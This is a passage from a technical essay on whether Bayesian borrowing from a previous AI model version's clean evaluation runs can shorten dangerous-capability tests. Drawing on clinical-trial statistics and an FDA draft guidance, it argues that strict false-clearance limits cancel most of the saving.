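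The weight on the old results falls if the new version succeeds at least twice in the 40 fresh runs. With one success, the weight is 0.81, still higher than at the start. With two it falls to 0.33, and with three to 0.05. A version with a 10% capability rate would succeed at least twice 92% of the time, so the mixture would usually discount the old results. A version at the 1% threshold would succeed that often only 6% of the time.

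Dynamic borrowing of this kind can therefore detect a large increase in capability but will usually miss an increase that only just makes the model dangerous. The same is true of any rule that sets the discount by comparing success counts, because when neither the old nor the new sample contains a success, the two appear to agree perfectly even if the underlying rates differ.

### Choosing the mixture weight and the vague part

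If the evaluator gives the old results a lower starting weight, the new version needs more clean runs to pass, but those runs quickly raise the weight. With a starting weight of 0.1, the new version passes after 106 clean runs, and by then the weight has risen to 0.90. With a starting weight of 0.9, it passes after 13 clean runs.

Analysts often choose this weight by asking experts how likely the old data are to be relevant. Ratta and colleagues argue that their answer means little unless the analyst also specifies the vague part. In the paper's example, a trial with normally distributed outcomes borrows information worth 100 patients. A weight of 0.5 with a vague part worth one patient leads to almost the same borrowing as a weight of 0.112 with a vague part worth 1/64 of a patient. In both cases the type I error rate peaks at about 17%, compared with 5% without borrowing.

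Making the vague part of the prior vaguer can increase borrowing, although the analyst probably intended the opposite. This happens because of an effect called Lindley's paradox. A very vague prior spreads its probability over a huge range of values, so it gives a low probability to any particular result. The informative prior can then give the result a higher probability than the vague one does, even when it fits badly. Ratta and colleagues prove that analysts can avoid this by lowering the weight as they make the vague part vaguer.

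They prove a similar result for yes-or-no outcomes, using Beta(ε, ε) as the vague part with ε close to zero. The theorem covers only samples with at least one success and one failure, so it does not apply to clean runs, which have no successes. After a clean run, a very small ε leaves a strong belief that the capability is absent. Beta(0.01, 0.01), for example, puts nearly half its probability on rates extremely close to zero and nearly half on rates extremely close to 100%, and a single clean run almost eliminates the high rates.

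The table shows how much the vague part matters in the running example. The informative part is Beta(1, 301) and the starting weight is 0.5 throughout.

| Vague part | Clean runs needed | Weight on the old results at clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 55 | 0.92 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 40 | 0.97 |
| Beta(1, 100) | 123 | 0.61 |

Statisticians often use Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(1, 1) as default vague priors for a rate. Both have an average of 50%, far above any rate an evaluator would expect for a rare capability. Beta(1, 100) has an average of about 1%, although it isn't vague in the usual sense. Using it therefore compares the old results with the possibility that worries the evaluator, that the new version is near the threshold. Forty clean runs are quite likely under both Beta(1, 100) and the prior based on the old results, so the weight on the old results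 rises only to 0.55.

In *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2025), Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues reach a related conclusion for normally distributed outcomes. They simulated trials of 20 patients that borrowed from an earlier study of 15, varying the weight, position, width and shape of the vague part. All four strongly affected the error rates. In trials with a single group of patients, centring a vague part that carried as much information as one patient on the old data let the type I error rate climb towards 100% as the old and new data diverged. Centring it on the border of the null hypothesis, which for an evaluator is the 1% threshold, prevented this.

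In the same simulations, making the vague part of the prior very vague left a high weight on the old data even when they differed moderately from the new data. A vague part with as much information as one patient let the weight fall sooner, but it could also distort the result in such a small trial. Weru and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the effects of each choice before using it. They also cite a proof that using a probability distribution over weights gives the same inference as using a fixed weight equal to the distribution's mean.

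Ratta and colleagues suggest asking experts which new result would leave them evenly split on whether the old data were still relevant, then calculating the weight from the answer. This is more concrete than the question about relevance it would replace. An evaluator might answer one success in 40 runs. If the vague part of the prior is flat, that answer implies a starting weight of 0.19, and the new version would need 78 clean runs.

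This question is easier to answer, but it only concerns what the evaluator would do after seeing a success. Answering it does not protect against a version whose rate has risen to 1% but which happens to produce only clean runs. To guard against that case, the evaluator has to choose a vague part that gives substantial weight to rates near the threshold, or set a fixed limit on the effective sample size.

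### Uses in AI evaluation

AI evaluators already use hierarchical statistical models, mainly to share information between tasks or between AI models tested at about the same time. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. It is designed for evaluations with many levels, such as repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The statistical model pulls each estimate towards the average of its group, most strongly where data are scarce.

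In one demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues use 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions to estimate the performance of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at 47% on coding (95% interval: 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (95% interval: 83% to 85%). A simple average over all the answers would mostly reflect reasoning, because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model instead places overall performance midway between the two areas, with a much wider interval.

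A second demonstration compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-4o on four benchmarks. GPT-4o does better on two of them, DS-1000 and BoolQ. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, the 95% intervals are 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o.

Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between these two models. That is a strong assumption, but the data could largely outweigh it because each model answered about 8,000 questions and succeeded on many of them. Their prior for the spread between subject areas has the same scale, and they still found a gap of 37 percentage points between coding and reasoning.

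If an evaluator used the same prior for successive versions that had only clean runs, no data would override it. The odds of success on GAIA's hardest level rose 11-fold between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Even if τ were 0.2, near the top of the range this prior allows, that rise would be more than eight standard deviations from the expected change.

The third demonstration is closer to a dangerous-capability test because the models work as agents. It uses 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA's 165 tasks, with ten repeats per task and, for some models, several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Luettgau and colleagues therefore propose a statistical model in which each task has its own success rate. They also use a looser prior, with a scale of 0.5, for the spread between AI models.

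Luettgau and colleagues suggest that evaluators could base priors on experience with models from the same family or developer. In their demonstrations, however, they share information across models through the hierarchy and don't use an earlier version's results as a prior for a later one.

*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents another hierarchical method, which addresses rare successes more directly. It estimates pass@k, the probability that a model solves a task at least once in k independent attempts. If a model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, for example, pass@1,000 is 63%, but an evaluator who made only 20 attempts would probably see no successes.

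Verine and colleagues assume that success rates on different tasks come from a common distribution, which they fit to the results on all the tasks. If that distribution is Beta(a, b), the expected pass@k for a new task is

1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta distribution's total probability 1. A task with no successes then gets a positive estimate if the model sometimes solves other tasks in the set.

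The paper tests the method on three sets of programming problems, including CodeContests and HumanEval. In one setting, where many success rates are at or near zero, adding a separate probability that a task's rate is exactly zero is especially informative. This would be a natural choice for dangerous capabilities, since an AI model may be completely unable to do some tasks. But fitting the distribution requires successes on at least some of the tasks. If every run fails, the best-fitting distribution puts all its probability at zero and predicts a pass@k of zero for every k.

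Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, use older models' results to rank a new one. They ran six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, ten times on each of 50 questions. They then calculated which position among the six best fitted a new model's pattern of answers. With 20 questions, the method placed each of five test models in one position with at least 65% probability. With ten or fewer, the probability of DeepSeek-R1's most likely position fell below 50%.

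This method needs fewer questions because older models' results show which questions separate strong models from weak ones. It would not work well for rare capabilities. When an older model failed a question all ten times, Xiao and colleagues set its success rate to 1% to avoid zeros in the calculation. That does no harm in a ranking, but in a test with a 1% threshold, this arbitrary figure would equal the threshold.

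None of these works uses an earlier version's results to shorten a dangerous-capability evaluation. The closest AI work among them is a simulation by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025). In *Don't Pass@k*, they propose using an older version's results as a prior for ranking a newer one. They simulated eight models answering 30 questions and changed each model's success rates slightly to represent an update. The order of the models changed in about 86% of 50,000 simulated updates. They built each updated model's prior from between one and 16 trials of its original on every question, and counted those trials at full weight.

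The old results made the rankings more accurate when the updated models had completed only a few trials. With 16 old trials per question, however, the rankings eventually became less accurate than those based on new results alone, because the old data outweighed the new. Hariri and colleagues leave the question of how much old data evaluators should use in practice to future work.

Their simulation was also easier than the evaluator's problem. The original models' average success rates ranged from 30% to 75%, so a few trials were enough to reveal a change. The random changes were also as likely to lower a model's success rates as to raise them, whereas new versions of real models tend to improve.

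## Why strict type I error control cancels the saving

Giving the previous version's 300 clean runs half weight cut the number of clean runs the new version needed from 298 to 148, and the robust mixture prior cut it to 40. But a model exactly at the 1% threshold passes the 148-run test 22.6% of the time and the 40-run test 67% of the time, so neither design keeps false clearance within 5%.

The evaluator could try to repair these designs by borrowing less or by demanding a higher posterior probability. Clinical trial statisticians have tried many such repairs, usually checking them by simulation. In *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved that no repair can work in many common situations, because once the error rate is back within its original limit, a test that borrows has no more power than the best test that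 ignores the old data.

### The theorem

The proof has four premises, stated here for an evaluator who has old results d₀ and is about to make n fresh runs with results D₁:

- **The old results are fixed.** The 300 clean runs have already happened and will stay the same however the fresh runs turn out.
- **The decision depends only on the fresh results.** The rule can use the old results in any way, but they enter it as constants, like the threshold.
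- **A uniformly most powerful test exists.** Among all tests of the fresh results that respect a given error limit, one has the highest power at every safe rate.
- **The limit applies at every dangerous rate.** False clearance must stay within 5% at 1%, 2% and every higher rate, including rates that the old results make implausible.

Write φ(D₁; d₀) for a borrowing rule that equals 1 if the evaluator clears the model and 0 otherwise. Because d₀ is a constant, this is simply a test of the fresh results. If it respects the error limit, it is one of the tests that the uniformly most powerful test matches or beats. So for every safe rate p,

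E_p[φ(D₁; d₀)] ≤ E_p[φ_UMP(D₁)],

where E_p is the average over fresh results when the true rate is p. The left side is the power of the borrowing rule, and the right side is the power of the best test without old data.

The proof also covers dynamic borrowing because the old results don't change, which makes a dynamic discount a function of the fresh results. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this can feel counterintuitive. To gain power without adding errors, a rule would have to borrow when two versions are alike and stop when they differ. It can't do this reliably because it depends only on the results, and a dangerous model will sometimes produce results that agree with a safe model's.

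For counts of successes, a uniformly most powerful test does exist. Take a safe rate p₁ and the threshold p₀. The probability of k successes in n runs at the safe rate, divided by its probability at the threshold, is

(p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n−k).

This ratio falls with every additional success. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test clears the model on the results with the highest ratios, adding results in descending order until it reaches the error limit. That order is always no successes, then one, then two, and so on, so the same test is best for every safe rate.

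Counts are whole numbers, so a test's type I error rate can rarely be exactly 5%. In theory, the best test makes up the difference by deciding borderline results with a random draw. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues leave out this draw because it would be unacceptable in practice.

### A trial in children

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a planned trial of a cancer treatment in 40 children. Earlier treatments had a response rate of 20%, and the trial has to show that the new one does better. A high rate is good here, so the treatment passes if enough children respond. Without borrowing, at least 13 children must respond, which would happen 4.3% of the time if the new treatment were no better than the earlier ones.

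In an earlier trial of the same treatment, 12 of 40 adults responded, a rate of 30%. Using those results lowers the number of responders the treatment needs to pass, but the type I error rate rises to 8.8% if that number is 12 and to 16% if it is 11. Raising the required posterior probability brings the error rate back within 5%, but every method then requires 13 responders again.

| Method | Responders needed at 95% posterior probability | Raised requirement | Responders then needed |
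|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | none | 13 |
| Power prior, weight 0.5 | 12 | 97% | 13 |
| Power prior, weight estimated from the data | 11 | 99% | 13 |
| Robust mixture prior, equal weights | 11 | 98% | 13 |
| Hierarchical model | 12 | 97% | 13 |

For the mixture prior, the paper's text gives 12 responders, but its own table of posterior probabilities shows 95.7% with 11.

Test-then-pool, a non-Bayesian method, gives the same result. The analyst first tests whether the children's response rate differs from the adults', then pools the two groups unless the test finds a difference. In this example, the analyst pools if between 7 and 18 children respond. The pooled analysis needs 23 responders among all 80 patients, and 12 adults have already responded, so 11 children are enough. Lowering the pooled test's significance level from 5% to 2% raises the number of responders needed to 25,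 which again means 13 children.

Borrowing can also make a test worse. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues construct a deliberately artificial method, "extreme borrowing", that uses the adult results only if children and adults have the same observed response rate. With 30 responders among 100 adults, this happens when exactly 12 children respond. The posterior probability is then 99.8%, higher than with 13, 14 or 15 responders.

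To bring the error within 5%, the analyst has to raise the requirement so far that the treatment passes with 12 responders, fails with 13 to 15 and passes again with 16 or more. If 40% of children really respond, the treatment passes this test 62% of the time, compared with 87% for the plain test. By the theorem, borrowing can't beat the best plain test, but it can do worse. It matches that test only if the posterior probability rises steadily as the results improve.

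### What the limit does to tests for rare capabilities

The evaluator can repair both borrowing designs by raising the required posterior probability from 95% to about 98.9% with half weight on the old runs, or to about 99.7% with the mixture prior. The new version would then need 299 clean runs under either design, the same number as under the zero-success rule.

In clinical trials, strict error control removes the extra power from borrowing earlier results, but the plain test in the children's trial still has a good chance of detecting an effective treatment. An evaluator who can do only 148 runs has no such alternative. A rule that clears a model when no run succeeds needs at least 299 runs to keep the chance of false clearance within 5%, whatever the earlier results were. Any sensible rule that clears a model on some result will also clear it on zero successes, so a shorter test that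 respects the limit can't clear any model.

The evaluator could bring false clearance down to the 5% limit by using a random draw to clear the model 22% of the time after 148 clean runs. But a model that never shows the capability would then also pass only 22% of the time, so the test wouldn't be useful.

| Design | Fresh clean runs needed | False clearance at a true rate of 1% | True rate at which false clearance is 5% | Chance of clearance at a true rate of 0.1% |
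|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-success rule | 299 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 74% |
| Power prior, weight 0.5 | 148 | 22.6% | 2.0% | 86% |
| Robust mixture, flat vague part | 40 | 67% | 7.2% | 96% |
| Full pooling | 0 | 100% | none | 100% |

Designs that borrow earlier results are ordinary tests for higher thresholds. At the usual 5% type I error limit, 148 clean runs rule out a 2% capability rate, while 40 rule out only a rate of 7.2%. Full pooling provides no protection against a version that has become dangerous.

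### Comparing designs fairly

A borrowing design will usually look better than a plain test if the two have different error rates. The table above, for example, shows the mixture design clearing a safe model 96% of the time, against 74% for the zero-success rule. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, recommend a comparison that removes this advantage:

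1. Fix the old results and find the borrowing design's highest error rate anywhere in the null hypothesis.
2. Loosen the plain test until it has the same error rate, keeping the number of fresh observations the same.
3. Compare the power of the two tests.

Some borrowing designs can't be brought back to the original error rate, so the comparison matches error rates by loosening the plain test, which can be set to any rate.

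Suppose the evaluator makes 299 fresh runs and pools them with the old 300 at full weight. Under the posterior probability rule, the evaluator can then clear the model with one success as well as with none. A model with a true rate of 0.1% now passes 96% of the time instead of 74%, but the false clearance rate also rises from 5% to 20%. A plain test, which doesn't need the old results, also allows one success in 299 runs if its false clearance limit is 20%, so it makes the same decisions and has the same power. Similarly, a plain test with a 22.6% limit requires 148 clean runs, the same number as the power prior with half weight.

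Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, make the same point about trials with a single group of patients. A Bayesian test with a fixed informative prior is the most powerful test at some higher or lower error rate, so different approaches become equivalent once they have the same error rate. For an evaluator who will accept only a clean record, the choice of prior, weight and discount therefore determines only the number of clean runs required.

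Simulations of more complicated trials mostly agree with the theorem. In *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025) compared 56 combinations of methods and settings in six case studies, most of them trials in children that borrowed data from adults. For yes-or-no outcomes, they added a random draw to the plain test so that its error rate exactly matched the borrowing method's. In 93.6% of all comparisons, the borrowing method's power was within one percentage point of the plain test's.

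Losses of power were larger than gains, and the worst losses came from methods that use a test or cut-off to decide how much to borrow. Test-then-pool lost up to 28 percentage points. The largest gain was 10.9 points, in a lupus trial, and Fauvel and colleagues attribute it to two causes. First, the standard test was far from the most powerful one available. It had 57% power, compared with 85% for a test that takes the control group's response rate as known. Second, the borrowing method's error rate was 3.1% only if that response rate was exactly 24%. When they let the response rate vary by five points either way, the error rate rose to as much as 5.5%. Against a plain test with the higher error rate, the gain was at most 1.7 points.

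### If the old results are not fixed

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that borrowing can add power if the old results are also random and come from the same distribution as the new ones. This amounts to treating both sets of results as one trial. If two versions share a capability rate of 1% or more, 300 runs will all be clean at most 4.9% of the time. An evaluator could plan a study of both versions in advance, make all 300 runs on the old one, and, if all are clean, clear the new one without running it.

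This plan stays within the limit only if the two versions have the same rate. As with any pooling, false clearance becomes more likely if capability has risen. The evaluator also has to choose the plan before seeing the old results. The 4.9% is an average that includes cases in which the archive isn't clean, so it doesn't apply if the evaluator decides to borrow because the archive is clean.

Treating the old results as random doesn't help if the old version has its own rate. In the 2023 paper, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues simulated a trial with 25 new patients and 20 old ones at half weight. With the old treatment exactly at the border of the null hypothesis, the borrowing test had an error rate of 1.7% and a power of 57%, while a plain test with the same error rate had a power of 65%. Chance variation in the old results moves the pass mark between repetitions, which adds noise to the decision.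 Kopp-Schneider and colleagues prove that this always reduces power for a fixed power prior with normally distributed outcomes.

Calderazzo and colleagues calculate error rates by fixing both the old results and the true rate, then averaging over possible new results. Friede and Röver (2026) object to this method in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*. In a statistical model where old and new patients share a rate, the old results are linked to the true rate, so Friede and Röver doubt that fixing both corresponds to any meaningful question. It would describe a world in which the old data stay the same in every repetition while the new data vary. As an extreme case, they fix all the data as well as the true rate, which makes the "error rate" of any test either 0 or 1.

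They argue that a Bayesian analysis is correctly calibrated on average over its prior, and that high error rates at particular values aren't necessarily a cause for concern. An analyst who suspects that old and new patients differ should give them separate rates in the model and state how much those rates might differ, rather than adjust the pass mark.

This objection is strongest when there is good reason to think that the rate hasn't changed. That is much less clear for a new version of an AI model. Further training can raise its capability rate without changing the archive, so the evaluator is worried about the case where the old results are fixed and the new rate is 1%. Giving the versions separate rates, as Friede and Röver suggest, leads to the hierarchical and commensurate priors. These describe the uncertainty better, but the theorem also applies to them if the evaluator keeps the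 strict limit.

### If no single test is best

The theorem also requires one test to be the most powerful at every safe rate. This condition fails when a study has several unknown rates. Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026), in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials*, study trials that give one treatment to several groups of patients. With two groups, the most powerful test uses only the first group's results if the treatment works only in that group, but pools both groups' results if it works equally well in both. No single test is therefore the most powerful in every case, and borrowing between groups can add power in some of them.

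An evaluator could test two new versions together and require 150 clean runs from each. If both were exactly at the threshold, all 300 runs would be clean 4.9% of the time. But if one version never succeeds and the other is at the threshold, all 300 runs will be clean 22% of the time, and the evaluator will clear a dangerous model. The first version's runs are certain to be clean, so they are no more informative about the second version than a fixed archive would be. Sauer and colleagues therefore advise against any borrowing when the error limit must hold separately in every group.

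In trials that compare a treatment with a control group, adding earlier control patients can raise power and lower the type I error rate at the same time, but only if those patients closely resemble the current ones. The 2023 paper calls this range the "sweet spot", a term it takes from earlier work. Outside it, the error rate can be much higher. In the paper's example, the intended rate is 2.5%, but the actual rate reaches 7% when the weight on the earlier data is estimated from the data and 100% when it is fixed at 0.5. A test of one model version against a fixed 1% threshold can't benefit in this way because it has no control group.

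Recording more than success or failure, such as which task each run used or how far the model got, may also allow a more powerful test than success counts alone. Suppose the evaluator knew that a model could succeed on only a third of the tasks. An overall rate of 1% would then mean an average of 3% on those tasks, and 99 clean runs on a random selection of them would be enough. Old results might help to identify these tasks, but the saving depends on the new version still being unable to do the others. Without an established link between the extra information and the capability rate, a dangerous model could produce the same records as a safe one, and the evaluator would still need 299 clean runs.

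### If the evaluator relaxes the limit

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues recommend giving up strict error control, rather than borrowing, when relevant old data exist. They see the main question as whether researchers can trust those data. If the old results are a good guide to the new rate, using them makes a wrong decision in the current trial less likely, even though the chance of error would be high if the true rate were one that the old results make improbable.

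Regulators sometimes accept this trade-off. The FDA's 2010 guidance on medical devices allows a looser error limit when a trial uses prior information. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues describe epilepsy studies in which the FDA accepted comparisons with historical patients, although the type I error rate of such designs can reach 100%.

*Bayesian methods* (Tomlinson, Al-Khafaji and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of Tigris, a planned septic shock trial that openly gives up strict type I error control in order to use fewer patients. The 150-patient trial tests a treatment that filters bacterial toxins from the blood. A conventional trial would need 542 patients for 80% power. The Tigris analysis gives 75% weight to results from 179 patients in an earlier trial. If 37% of treated patients and 44% of controls died in Tigris, the probability that the treatment works would be 96%, compared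 with 80% from the new patients alone.

Even if death rates in the two groups were identical, the old results would leave that probability at 87%. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that the design has a higher type I error rate, and that a stricter pass mark would cancel the gain in power, so their prior would offer no advantage if error control were the top priority.

An evaluator who relaxed the false clearance limit to 10% would need 230 clean runs, and one who accepted 22.6% would need 148. The old results would not change how often a model at the threshold passes either test. The evaluator could use them only to argue that the new version is unlikely to be at or above the threshold, so the higher false clearance rate is acceptable.

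## Error rules that let earlier results count

The strict 5% limit depends only on how often a dangerous model would pass the test, not on how likely the new version is to be dangerous, which earlier results could help estimate. Statisticians have proposed other error rules that use this probability, and some would let an evaluator clear a model after fewer than 299 clean runs.

### The chance that a cleared model is dangerous

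Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the new version's capability rate is 1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. The evaluator clears the model after 148 clean runs, the number required when the old results had half weight. A version at 1% passes this test 22.6% of the time, and a version at 0.1% passes 86.2% of the time. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore

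(0.1 × 0.226) / (0.1 × 0.226 + 0.9 × 0.862) = 2.8%.

After 299 clean runs, it is 0.7%. Both figures are below 5%, even though the shorter test breaks the strict limit.

Arjas and Gasbarra (2023), in *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?*, call this chance the false discovery probability. They propose that regulators limit it instead of the type I error rate. If C(p) is the probability of clearance at a capability rate p, and π(p) is the prior, the general formula is

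∫_{p ≥ p₀} C(p) π(p) dp / ∫ C(p) π(p) dp.

They mainly argue that a regulator who sees a positive result needs to know how likely it is to be false, which the type I error rate doesn't show. Suppose every drug trial has a 5% type I error rate and 80% power. If one treatment in five works, 20% of positive results are false. If one in ten works, 36% are false. The strict limit can also be inadequate for AI models. If half of new versions showed the capability in 1% of runs and half in 0.1%, 6.3% of those that passed the 299-run test would be dangerous.

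The false discovery probability is also easy to control. If the evaluator clears a model only when the posterior probability of danger is below 5%, the false discovery probability is an average of those posterior probabilities, so it is also below 5%. This holds however often the evaluator checks the results, whereas limiting the type I error requires accounting for every check.

The guarantee holds only if the prior is right. The table shows what happens if the 10% is wrong.

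| Prior chance that the new version is at 1% | Chance that it is dangerous after 148 clean runs | After 299 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 20.8% | 6.3% |

The 148-run test keeps the chance of danger below 5% only if the prior chance is below about 17%, while the 299-run test allows a prior chance of up to about 44%. If the assumed rate for a safe version were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, 148 clean runs would leave a 5% chance of danger, because a version at 0.5% is harder to tell apart from one at 1%.

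Old results can justify only part of the 10% prior for the new version. Suppose that before testing the old version, the evaluator thought its rate was equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Its 300 clean runs would lower the chance that the rate was 1% to 6.2%. To reach 10% for the new version, the evaluator must also assume about a 4% chance that the update raised a safe version's rate to 1%, and the old runs provide no evidence about that. If the chance of such an increase were 20%, the prior chance that the new version is dangerous would be 25%, and 148 clean runs of the new version would lower it to 8%.

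Arjas and Gasbarra suggest using two priors. Regulators would approve a sceptical prior for deciding that a treatment works, and the trial's sponsor would choose a more optimistic one for deciding to abandon the trial. If the choice of prior is a serious concern, they also suggest requiring a minimum number of patients before any decision. For AI models, the evaluator could set the prior for clearing a model, and the developer could set the prior for abandoning a test.

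### Thresholds based on the costs of errors

The evaluator could also derive the acceptable chance of danger from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider (2022), in *Robust Incorporation of Historical Information with Known Type I Error Rate Inflation*, describe the standard rule. If a false clearance costs 1 and failing to clear a safe model costs κ, the evaluator minimises the expected cost by clearing the model when

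P(dangerous | results) < κ / (1 + κ).

A 5% threshold is therefore right if a false clearance is 19 times as bad as failing to clear a safe model. With the 10% prior and the same two capability rates, a higher ratio requires more clean runs.

| How many times worse a false clearance is | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 83 |
| 100 | 1% | 267 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 521 |
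| 10,000 | 0.01% | 775 |

This rule has the advantage of making the evaluator state how bad each error would be, unlike a conventional 5% limit. But it does not always shorten the test. A 148-run test is justified only if a false clearance is less than about 34 times as bad as failing to clear a safe model, and a 299-run test only if it is less than about 135 times as bad. An evaluator who believed that a false clearance could cause a catastrophe would need more runs than the strict limit requires, even after counting the earlier results.

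### Averaging the error rate over a design prior

The strict limit applies to the worst case, a model exactly at the threshold. The average type I error rate also takes in models further above it, which are less likely to pass:

∫_{p ≥ p₀} C(p) π_D(p | p ≥ p₀) dp.

Here π_D is the design prior, which describes the true capability rates the designer expects the test to face. It can differ from the analysis prior, which the evaluator combines with the results. In *Beyond the classical type I error* (2023), Best, Ajimi and colleagues propose measures of this kind for trials with informative priors. The journal version (2024) argues that such measures may be more appropriate because these trials cannot strictly control the classical error rate.

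If dangerous versions were equally likely to have any rate from 1% to 10%, the 148-run test would clear 1.7% of them on average, and requiring 89 clean runs would be enough to keep that average to 5%. If their rates were instead spread evenly between 1% and 2%, the evaluator would need 211 clean runs for the same 5%.

We can't tell from an archive of clean runs which of these design priors is right. If capability tends to grow gradually, a dangerous version whose predecessor showed no capability is more likely to be just above the threshold than far above it, which would favour the longer test. Old results showing that danger is unlikely also don't lower the average error rate, because that rate doesn't take into account how likely a version is to be dangerous.

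### A higher limit agreed in advance

Regulators could keep a limit on the worst-case error rate but raise it when good earlier data exist. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) defends this approach, with regulators deciding case by case, based mainly on how confident they are in the earlier information. Unlike the previous rules, this one still limits how often a dangerous model passes, even if the prior is wrong.

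Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider give a formula for the new limit:

τ_w = (1 − w)τ + wτ_π,

where τ is the ordinary limit, τ_π is the error rate of a test that borrows fully, and w is the trust placed in the old data, from 0 to 1. With w = 0.5, the test takes on half of the extra error that full borrowing would cause.

They simulated a trial with normally distributed outcomes, an ordinary type I error limit of 2.5% and 50 earlier observations that favoured the treatment. The number of patients needed for 80% average power fell roughly in a straight line, from 214 without borrowing to 91 with full borrowing. The type I error rate rose as the number of patients fell.

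The formula is harder to apply to counts of rare successes. With 299 fresh runs, full borrowing allows one success and has a false clearance rate of 20%. Half trust would set the limit at 12.5%, but no fixed cutoff for successes in 299 runs gives that rate, so the evaluator would have to toss a coin whenever there was exactly one success. It would be simpler to agree on a limit and calculate the required number of clean runs from it. A 15% limit requires 189 clean runs, and a 20% limit requires 161.

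The formula gives the true error rate only if the old results are fixed and the evaluator chooses w without looking at the new ones. Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider also tested a weight that depends on how well the two sets of data agree. Because the formula doesn't apply to such a weight, they added a hard limit of 15%. With 100 patients, the results matched those of a fixed weight of about 0.95, close to full borrowing. With 20 patients, they matched those of a weight of 0.75, mainly because of the hard limit.

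Calderazzo and colleagues extend the method to trials that add earlier control patients to a current control group, where full borrowing can push the type I error rate towards 100%. They first calculate κ_B, the significance level at which a plain test would make the same decision as full borrowing. They then keep it between a floor and a ceiling:

κ = max(min(κ_B, α_up), α_low).

The type I error rate can't exceed the ceiling, α_up, because the test is never more lenient than a plain test at that level. The floor, α_low, limits the loss of power when the old data are misleading. The ceiling has to be above the ordinary limit, or the test would never be more lenient than a plain test at that limit and could only lose power. A second version of the method returns gradually to the plain test as the old and new control groups diverge.

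The main derivation assumes normally distributed outcomes with a known variance, and an appendix covers yes-or-no outcomes. An evaluator could use this method only when rerunning the old version as the control group alongside the new one.

### Assuming a limit on the difference between versions

In *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Kimura and Tamano (2026) keep the ordinary error limit but apply it only to cases where the old and new data are no more than a Wasserstein distance ρ apart, which the analyst assumes to be true. This distance is the smallest average change in outcomes and patient characteristics needed to turn one distribution into the other. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two success rates can then differ by at most ρ.

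The method, BOND, calculates the largest bias such a difference could cause and subtracts it from the estimated treatment effect before testing. It then sets the amount of borrowing to maximise an approximate measure of worst-case power. Kimura and Tamano report that, in simulations and an application to a real trial, BOND kept the intended error rate when old and new patients differed in unmeasured ways, and was more efficient than standard borrowing methods.

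The proof assumes large samples, independent outcomes and a true difference within ρ. Kimura and Tamano acknowledge that the weight on the old data must fall to zero if the analyst allows for a difference of any size. The test also divides by an estimated standard error, which is zero when every run is clean, so an evaluator could not apply it directly to the 300 old runs.

A simple exact calculation can use the same assumption. If the new version is at 1% and its rate is at most ρ higher than the old version's, the old version's rate was at least 1% − ρ. The probability that all 300 old runs and n new ones are clean is then at most

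(1 − 0.01 + ρ)^300 × 0.99^n.

To keep this below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 new clean runs if ρ is 0.2 percentage points, 149 if it is 0.5 and 269 if it is 0.9. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold increase in capability but only 0.9 points, so allowing for it removes most of the saving. The 5% covers both sets of runs together, as in any plan that treats the old results as random. Once the old runs are known to be clean, a version at 1% passes the 149-run test 22% of the time.

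### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in January, allows drug companies to use several of these rules. It describes three ways to set the criterion for a successful trial:

- The company can choose a posterior probability threshold that keeps the type I error rate within the usual limit, typically 2.5%. This suits trials with a prior that adds no outside information, and trials that use Bayesian methods only to adapt the design as results arrive.
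- If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the company and the FDA can interpret the posterior probability directly. A 98% probability that a drug works leaves a 2% probability that it doesn't, and they can decide whether that is low enough.
- The criterion can reflect a drug's risks and benefits, or minimise the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one.

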